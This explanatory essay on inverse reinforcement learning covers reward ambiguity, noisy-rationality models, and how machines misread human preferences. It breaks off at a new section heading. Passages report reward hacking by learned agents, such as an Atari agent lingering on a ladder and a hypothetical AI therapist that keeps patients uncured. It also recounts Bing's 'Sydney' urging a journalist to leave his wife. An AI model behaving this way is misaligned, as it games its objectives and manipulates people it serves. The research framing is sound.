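# Learning human preferences from observed behaviour: the limits of inverse reinforcement learning, and the alternatives

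## How a machine infers goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the agent, and a policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1990s and have since used IRL to study animals, train robots and predict drivers' routes.

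The problem also matters for AI safety, because a machine that acts on a person's behalf needs an objective, and people are bad at writing objectives down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. If a machine could learn the objective by watching people, the designer would not have to write it down. Researchers disagree about how much a machine can learn this way, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the method.

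### Driving as a decision problem

Consider driving home along a motorway. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as their main example because they could drive competently and still could not specify a reward function for "driving well". (They suggest that the true one is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English and hard to compute from the position of a car.)

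At each moment the car is in some state: its lane, its speed, and the positions of nearby cars. The driver takes an action, such as moving one lane to the left. The state and action determine only the probabilities of the next state, because other drivers are not fully predictable. The reward function might give a large negative number to a collision, a small negative number to leaving the road, and a small positive number to being in the right-hand lane. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. The driver's policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

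A sensible driver cares about the rest of the trip as well as the next second, so the model adds up rewards over time. It usually counts later rewards for less, which is called discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its size. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 today. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

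V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function R and finds a policy with the highest value, typically by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers R from observed behaviour.

### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer has a model of the environment, measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, and measurements of the agent's sensory inputs. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Rudolf Kalman had posed a related problem in control theory, inverse optimal control, in 1964.

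In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) recast the problem in terms of Markov decision processes and gave the first algorithms for solving it in that setting. They had two uses in mind, apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by observing a demonstrator, and scientific research into what reward function a natural system is optimising. Two of their three algorithms need the demonstrator's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of trajectories, or records of how the demonstrator moved from state to state, which is the more realistic case. All three assume that the observed behaviour is optimal.

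### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

A machine could learn a direct mapping from states to actions without inferring a reward function. This works well for some tasks, but motorway traffic is different every time, so replaying yesterday's steering is of little use today. Abbeel and Ng argue that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A machine that has the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes.

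Abbeel and Ng tested the idea on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward hidden from the learner. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. One program copied the demonstrator's action in any square where it had seen the demonstrator, and moved at random elsewhere. Another program, which learned a reward function, came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying program needed. It had an advantage, because Abbeel and Ng had set it up to describe the reward in terms of the 64 regions.

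Economists also value being able to use inferred preferences to predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data alone cannot show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute how the market would behave under other rates.

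The second attraction is that the machine may outperform the demonstrator. A machine that only copies behaviour will copy the demonstrator's mistakes too, whereas one that has the demonstrator's reward function can search for the best policy under it, and may find one that the demonstrator would have missed. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes. Global route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

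Such successes do not show that the machine has learned the demonstrator's goals. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a policy which does at least as well as the demonstrator, less a small margin, on the demonstrator's own unknown reward function, but the algorithm does not have to discover that function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as collisions or time in the right-hand lane. If the machine's policy produces the same discounted totals of each feature as the demonstrator's, the two policies earn the same reward whatever the weights are. So the machine can drive as well as the demonstrator even if the reward function it infers is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish imitating a person from understanding their preferences. A wrong reward function is acceptable for imitation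 if it produces good behaviour, but understanding preferences requires the reward function itself to be right, which is much harder to achieve.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the condition for a finite set of states. Write a₁ for the action that the policy takes in each state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

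(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state, P_a is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that, from every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under a₁ as under any other action.

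If every reward is zero, both sides of the condition are zero, so it holds for any policy. Any behaviour is therefore optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything. Doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each also preserves the condition.

Potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate include in their analysis, is a less obvious change. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over many steps these additions cancel in a chain, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. A driver who receives a bonus for entering a tunnel and loses all of it by the exit will drive exactly like one who is indifferent to tunnels.

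Doubling, shifting or shaping a reward function does little harm, since the ranking of all policies stays the same. The all-zero function destroys the ranking but is easy to spot. Plausible alternatives are more troublesome. Suppose a driver crosses the same bridge every morning. The bridge may be the fastest way, or the driver may like the view, or dislike the hills on the other road. These explanations all fit every morning so far, but they predict different behaviour when the bridge closes. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with only four states, in which at least three reasonable reward functions, each with its high value in a different state, explain the same policy. More varied observations would rule out some of the candidates, which is presumably why Russell's definition includes a variety of circumstances.

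Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function that maximises the gap in value between the observed policy's action and the next best action. They capped the size of the rewards, because otherwise multiplying them all would widen the gap without limit. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero and so favours simple explanations. The result is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

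Abbeel and Ng turned this maximum-margin idea into a loop. In each round, the algorithm finds the feature weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny lead. Judged by eye, the program could reproduce each of five driving styles in a simulator from two minutes of demonstration. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the considerate style and +0.234 for the style of hitting as many cars as possible.

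Still, the margin is a rule of thumb. There is no reason why a person's real preferences should put the best option as far ahead of the second best as possible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the approach also has trouble with imperfect demonstrators. If a driver sometimes takes a wrong turn, there may be no reward function that makes this behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

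### Allowing for mistakes

The usual repair is to assume that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, without always choosing the best. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best action.

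Suppose someone chooses between coffee and tea each morning, and a machine considers two hypotheses. Either the person values coffee 1 more than tea, or they value tea 1 more than coffee. Let β be 1, and let the machine start with even odds. A coffee-lover then chooses coffee with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and a tea-lover chooses it with probability 1/(e + 1), about 27%. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.72, so each choice of coffee multiplies by e the odds that the person prefers coffee. After three coffees the odds are e³, about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. If the person chose tea on the fourth morning, the odds would fall to e², about 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

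The all-zero reward function now makes a testable prediction, that an indifferent person picks coffee half the time. Such a person picks three coffees in a row with probability 12.5%, against 39% for the coffee-lover. After ten coffees in a row, the data favour the coffee-lover by about 45 to 1, whereas if we assumed perfect optimality, no number of coffees could distinguish the two.

The conclusion depends heavily on β, however. At β = 3, one coffee gives the same odds of 20 to 1, while at β = 0.1, three coffees raise the probability only to 57%. The choices depend on β multiplied by the gap in value, so the machine cannot use them to distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one. The ambiguity is far worse if the machine does not know what kind of mistakes the person makes. The calculation also assumes that the person is not experimenting and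 that the policy stays the same from one morning to the next.

Ramachandran and Amir apply this reasoning to whole reward functions. The machine starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function before any behaviour is observed, and updates these probabilities with each action it sees. The designer can use the prior to include outside knowledge. For example, if most states probably matter very little, the designer can choose a prior that favours rewards near zero. Under one such prior, and with a complete and optimal policy to observe, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's older heuristic algorithm returns, so using that algorithm amounts to making a particular assumption about which rewards are likely.

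The Bayesian method assigns a probability to each reward function that could explain the behaviour. To choose how to act, the machine can optimise the probability-weighted average of these functions, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method in simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, using agents that had either stopped learning early or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is decent evidence for methods that tolerate noise, though the simulated agents' mistakes were fairly mild.

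Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential rule to entire paths, so a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over routes match the demonstrators' average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The principle selects the most evenly spread of these, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

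A model that works action by action can give equally good routes different probabilities simply because of where the roads fork. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, this model splits the traffic evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. A model that works with whole paths gives each route a third.

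To compare the methods, Ziebart and colleagues collected twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. Always guessing the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance driven. The maximum-margin model matched 75.3%, the action-by-action model 77.3%, and maximum entropy 78.8%. The differences are statistically significant but not large. They also only show how well each model predicted routes, since the test had no independent record of what the drivers cared about. Maximum causal entropy, a later version for environments with chance events, had become the most popular form of IRL by 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

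Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference, and Skalse and Abate describe IRL as roughly the same idea. Rawat and Rust trace the exponential formula to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person is responding to.

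## Three ways that watching people yields the wrong desires

A household robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning could learn the wrong goal in three ways. It may correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but then adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. It may infer that the person wants to drink coffee when they are trying to give it up and keep lapsing. Or it may assume that the person wants coffee for its own sake when they drink it only to stay awake at work. These errors are easy to confuse, but fixing one may not fix the others.

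### Taking on the person's desire

If we try to align a machine by having it learn a person's reward function from observation and then act on that function, it can take on the person's desires as its own. We can call this error adoption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed it out in 2016 with the example of coffee. People's behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee, and a robot can learn this by IRL, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". A robot that has adopted the desire may compete with its owner for coffee.

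A machine that adopts a person's desires as its own does no harm in many of the tasks on which researchers have tested IRL, so the problem is easy to overlook. A program that learns to drive from a human driver replaces that driver, and "my car should not hit anything" is a good goal for whoever is driving. Adoption causes problems when the person and the machine are both present and the desire refers to whoever holds it. Russell (2023), in *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, calls such desires indexical goals. Drinking coffee is one, since Russell gains nothing if a robot drinks it. Becoming ruler of the universe is another. Common goals, such as mitigating climate change, please everyone no matter who achieves them, so a machine could safely share them. But people have many indexical goals, and Russell concludes that "Imitation learning is not alignment".

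In terms of reward functions, the coffee drinker's function assigns high reward to states in which *the holder of the function* drinks coffee. If the machine puts itself in the holder's place, it will want to drink the coffee. If it keeps the person as the holder, it will make coffee for them. The Future of Life Institute describes the second outcome, in which the robot learns from the morning routine that coffee is important to the human and makes it without being asked.

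Neither more observation nor a better model of human error would prevent adoption, because the machine has already inferred the person's desires correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the flaw easy to fix, because a designer can give the machine the fixed objective of increasing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. But this fix assumes that the machine has an explicit objective that the designer can set separately from what the machine learns about people.

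Developers build language models somewhat differently, first training them to predict text, most of which people wrote. Russell's written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), describes this as a kind of imitation learning. People choose their words in pursuit of goals, such as winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them, and a model that learns to imitate those choices may pick up the goals as well. Russell's example is "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which told the journalist Kevin Roose at great length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum later that year, adds that nobody can determine which human-like objectives a model has or what might activate them.

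*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives more recent evidence of the same kind. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business promised to hand over a customer's order itself and described the blazer and tie it was wearing. According to the paper, a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, a lot of them human, and later training selects and refines one of these as the assistant. Such cases make it fairly clear that a human point of view can carry over into a machine. They are weaker evidence that human desires do, since a model that writes "our bodies" need not do anything to obtain sugar, and the later training may remove some human goals while leaving others.

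### Reading a mistake as a desire

Suppose someone is trying to give up coffee but drinks it on 15 of 20 mornings. A machine applies the noisily rational model with β = 1 and starts with even odds between two hypotheses: the person values coffee one unit more than going without, or one unit less. As in the choice between coffee and tea, each coffee multiplies the odds in favour of "wants coffee" by e, and each abstention divides them by e. With ten more coffees than abstentions, the odds reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of "wants coffee".

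More data makes this worse. After 40 mornings at the same rate, the odds are e²⁰, about 485 million to 1. Assuming the person is less reliable only delays the problem. At β = 0.1, the odds are just 2.7 to 1 after 20 mornings, but they are back to 22,000 to 1 after 200.

Checking the machine's predictions would also fail to reveal that it is wrong about what the person wants. Under the model with β = 1, a person who wants coffee drinks it 73% of the time, or 14.6 mornings out of 20, which is close to the actual figure of 15.

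The noisily rational model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one. A person who gives in to an unwanted craving on three mornings out of four breaks this assumption. The designer could add a third hypothesis, that the person wants to abstain but gives in 75% of the time. This fits the twenty mornings about as well as the hypothesis that the person wants coffee, so the machine would be undecided instead of confidently wrong. Some researchers hope to go further by modelling specific human biases in detail. The cure for adoption clearly does not help, because a robot devoted entirely to the person's reward would still keep supplying coffee if it wrongly inferred that the person wanted it.

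People also act against their own desires because they are mistaken about the facts, or have failed to notice them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy junction. An observer who assumes that the person knows about the bike lane might think they are trying to get hit by a bicycle. In fact the person has not distinguished the lane from the pavement. The observer infers a desire that the person does not have because the two have different concepts of the street.

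Standard IRL is prone to this error because it assumes the demonstrator plans with the true transition probabilities, T, which are the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. Rane and colleagues suppose instead that people plan with a simplified picture of the situation, called a construal, with its own transition probabilities, T̃. The observer must then infer the reward function and the construal together.

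In the main example, Alice prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. If Alice does not realise that the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who overlooks her ignorance will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of grid mazes in which some squares of each building, called notches, let a walker through. They simulated a walker who preferred the bakery but treated every building as solid. In one of three mazes she could still reach the bakery, and she went there. In the other two she went to the restaurant instead. A program that inferred only rewards relied on the number of visits and concluded with confidence that she preferred the restaurant. A program that inferred rewards and construals together concluded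 correctly that she preferred the bakery. A walker who prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the notches would take all three routes, whereas a preference for the restaurant would not explain the trip to the bakery.

The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people, and asked whether the walker knew about the notches and which goal she preferred. People's answers were much closer to those of the joint program. This is some evidence that people routinely allow for what others have failed to notice, although the question about notches may have prompted them to do so. The joint program also had an easy task, because it only had to consider whether the walker understood notches, while an observer on a real street must first think of the possible misunderstanding.

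How much could it cost to ignore construals? Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the gap in performance between a learner that allows for the construal and one that does not:

gap ≤ γ·R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D is the greatest difference between T and T̃ for any state and action. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the same misunderstanding can do far more harm when the distant future counts for more. This is a worst case, and many misunderstandings will do little harm.

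More trips in the same three mazes would only have increased the reward-only program's confidence in its answer. The observer would learn more by changing what Alice knows. If someone tells her that the building is unlocked, her next trip will show which coffee she prefers.

### Reading a means as an end

People can also mislead an observer even when their beliefs are true and they make no mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. The person may enjoy vegetables more, or may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. In the first case a helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream. In the second case, health is a terminal goal, which the person wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental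 goal, which they want for what it leads to.

This confusion can do harm. Marklund and colleagues constructed a very small environment in which giving a machine some reward for each step towards the person's goal discourages it from getting there.

The environment has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward, M. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so leaving it takes at least 1/ε steps on average. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

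Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. An agent that always moves takes 17 steps per round on average, 15 in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst possible policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, earning −1 per step.

The *value* of a state includes the rewards that the agent can expect later. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal a value of 18.9. The immediate rewards of these states are 0, −1 and 20, respectively. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward, but its value is nearly as high as the terminal goal's because the agent can get from one to the other in a single step.

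Suppose the machine learns a reward function r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V:

r̂ = (1 − w)·r + w·V

Here w is the degree of confusion between means and ends, from 0 to 1. The table below shows the results for three values of w. The middle columns give the average reward per step according to r̂.

| Confusion (w) | Staying at the instrumental goal | Always moving | Machine's choice | True reward per step |
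|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 1.12 | Move | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.22 | Move | 1.12 |
| 15% | 1.66 | 1.26 | Stay | −1.00 |

The confusion does no harm below about 13%, but above that the machine follows the worst possible policy. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a confusion of about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed degree of confusion above zero, the machine will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

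The terminal goal gives a large reward, but the machine must wait a long time between visits. The instrumental goal gives a much smaller reward under r̂, but gives it on every step. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in other environments where the best states are hard to revisit and the machine can linger in an unrewarding state on the way to them.

The confused reward function gives the agent part of a state's value as reward on every step it spends there. Potential shaping avoids this problem because, without discounting, it adds no reward when the agent stays in the same state.

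Such confusion can easily arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. In a common version, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that the person judges each clip by the total reward within it, but people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends.

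Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where each clip shows a single step and both clips begin in the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the states where the clips end. The learning method has no separate term for value, so it records a difference in value as a difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant, so w is 100%. In the three-state environment with ε = 1/15, the machine then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is more than about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward function is a mixture of reward and value.

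At least one case outside this toy example suggests the same problem. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder on the way to a key, and the level ends soon afterwards. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. A programmer can make the same mistake when writing a reward function by hand. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent they rewarded for riding a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal endlessly.

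Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer. If the AI has learned to value the short abstentions as ends in themselves, it may keep asking for them and never cure the patient, since a cured patient leaves and the rewards stop. Similarly, a machine rewarded for steps towards being switched off might keep taking them without ever finishing. These are only thought experiments, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. It is therefore unclear how often the problem will be severe in practice.

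Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not solve this problem, because the result about single-step clips already assumes unlimited data. Modelling human bias will not help either, since the person chose sensibly and there is no bias to correct. A machine designed to maximise the person's reward would still sit at the top of the ladder, because it would have inferred that the person wants this.

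A more promising idea is to model the person's foresight. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus their own estimate of what will follow. The machine fits the rewards and the estimates as two separate functions. If a chess player usually prefers clips that end with the capture of the opponent's queen, the machine can attribute this to the player's expectation of winning rather than to a fondness for capturing queens.

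This method can also handle some false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers the robot to go left. A method that assumes correct beliefs would infer a large reward at the left edge, while theirs infers only that the person *expects* good things to follow from being there.

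They prove that the reward function recovered in this way correctly ranks long-run outcomes under two main assumptions: some reward function represents the person's preferences, and the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The method still needs suitable data. In the three-state example, comparisons between single-step clips with the same starting state reveal the person's estimates of the future but give no direct information about the rewards, so the machine would need other comparisons to separate the two.

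Another option is to show people whole episodes, so they don't have to predict what happens next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses full trajectories instead of short segments, partly to reduce errors from a wrong model of human preferences. This is practical for a short simulated task, but much less practical for a decision whose results take years to appear.

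Both remedies may leave some confusion between means and ends, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that the two can be perfectly separated. A small remaining error may matter more in a more capable machine. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but highly competent pursuit of a fixed and slightly wrong objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe.

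## The view that behaviour is enough if human error is modelled

The noisily rational model fails for someone who wants to give up coffee but drinks it on three mornings out of four, because it treats every lapse as a random slip. One response is to keep IRL but model human error more accurately. Human errors follow patterns. For example, people give in to immediate temptations, act on false beliefs, and underestimate how long work will take. A machine that models these patterns can allow for them when it infers desires from behaviour.

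The best reason to expect this to work is that people already do it. If a friend on a diet accepts a slice of cake, few of us conclude that the diet was fake. We know roughly how temptation works and allow for it. Supporters of this view want to put that knowledge into a form a machine can use.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. They had in mind cases such as a daily smoker who wants to quit.

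The bias they chose is hyperbolic discounting. Under ordinary discounting, the ranking of two rewards a day apart stays the same as they draw nearer, but people's rankings often change. Many would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Dividing each reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k is the strength of the bias, reproduces this reversal. With k at 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. A month ahead, the $110 is worth about $3.44 and the $100 about $3.23, so the person prefers the $110.

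Such a person's behaviour depends on whether they foresee their own change of mind. A naive person plans as if their future self will share their current priorities, whereas a sophisticated person knows that those priorities will change.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a walk through a small town that has a vegetarian café and two identical donut shops. Suppose a donut is worth 10, a meal at the café is worth 24, and k is 1. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps away. The café is 8 steps away by a route that passes the other donut shop, or 10 steps by a detour that avoids it. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 24/9, or 2.67, and the nearer donut shop 10/5, or 2, so a naive walker sets out for the café by the short route. Four steps later, a donut is one step away and has a discounted value of 5, while the café is four steps away and has a discounted value of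 4.8. The walker goes in and eats a donut. A sophisticated walker predicts this and takes the detour, because its discounted value of 24/11, or 2.18, is still higher than that of the nearer donut shop.

An observer can infer the walker's preferences from the path. Someone who simply preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer shop. The naive walker's path makes sense if the café is worth more than 18, since otherwise they would not have set out for it, and less than 25, since otherwise they would have walked past the donuts.

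The program assigns probabilities to a large set of possible walkers, each with its own values for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, strength of discounting, type (naive, sophisticated or unbiased) and level of random noise. The probabilities start out equal within fixed ranges, and the program updates them according to how likely each walker would be to take the observed path. It can therefore assign probability to several explanations at once. For example, if the detour passes a closed noodle shop, the walker may have been avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

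In one test, the same walker ended up at a donut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. The program put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them chose the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it is some evidence against the idea that people take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one.

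Two other experiments give firmer support. In one, 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before rated temptation as the best explanation of both the donut and the detour. In the other, another 71 people explained the walks without this background, and they mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the walks only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

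So the program reasons somewhat as people do. This agreement doesn't show that either is right, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues name a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work. Still, the example suggests that a machine observing the coffee drinker should look for a walk to work by a longer route that avoids the coffee shop. One such walk would be strong evidence, while another month of ordinary mornings might leave the machine undecided.

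### A wrong picture of how the world works

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) consider a different kind of error. They suppose that people choose sensibly, apart from some random noise, but are mistaken about what their actions will do. A novice driver who skids on ice wants to stay on the road as much as anyone, but expects the car to respond as it would on dry tarmac.

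The method has two stages. The machine first observes a person doing tasks with known goals, and fits the beliefs about cause and effect that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. It then holds these beliefs fixed and uses them to infer the person's goals in new tasks. The first stage needs several tasks, because if the data only showed someone steering towards a single target, the machine could explain every action by assuming the person expects any button to take them straight there.

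In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a walker with false beliefs about its own moves, while the two-stage method recovered them accurately. A program that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method's accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on known goals. The program of Rane and colleagues worked without known goals, but on a much simpler problem.

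Reddy and colleagues also tested the first stage on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. The program searched for a version of the game's physics under which the players' clumsy flying would have been close to optimal, and found one that ran more slowly than the real game. It then assisted the players by working out, for each button press, where the player expected the craft to go and choosing the action that would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

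However, nobody could check what the players believed. Slow reflexes might look much the same as a belief that the game is slow, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the true physics may plan with a simpler version because it is easier. The distinction would matter for predicting what a player will do after more practice, though it hardly matters for landing a spacecraft. The experiment with people also tested only assistance, and the researchers tried to recover unknown rewards only in simulation.

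### Habits and short foresight

The noisily rational model also treats each mistake as independent of the last. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is the shortest of several. If the model is already given the person's goal, which is just to get to work quickly, it still predicts route B on the fifth day, whereas most people would predict A.

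Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of to separate actions or paths:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but they stick to whichever they have. The machine can therefore use each action to help predict the next.

They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare soup together. The standard noisily rational model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model adapted to each player during a single game of less than three minutes and did nearly as well as a model trained on many other recordings of people.

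In these tests the machine was given the goal of the game. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward when it is unknown, and they expect theirs to do better. This is plausible, but the change also weakens the evidence from behaviour. Once the machine has learned that someone drinks coffee on 75% of mornings, observing more mornings reveals nothing further about the desire behind the habit. That would prevent the absurd confidence of 22,000 to 1 after enough mornings, but the machine would still favour "wants coffee", because it assumes that good policies are more common than bad ones.

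People also look only a short way ahead, and how far depends on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, build this into IRL. They assume that a person's reward function stays the same, but the number of steps they look ahead varies with the situation. The person adds up rewards explicitly over those steps and roughly estimates what follows. The researchers fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. On new episodes, it predicted people's actions correctly 64.7% of the time for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

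These are large gains in prediction, but the inferred reward function was consistent with the one the standard method found. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from a better model of how people plan, and it is much less clear that the machine learned more about what they wanted.

### Learning the errors from data

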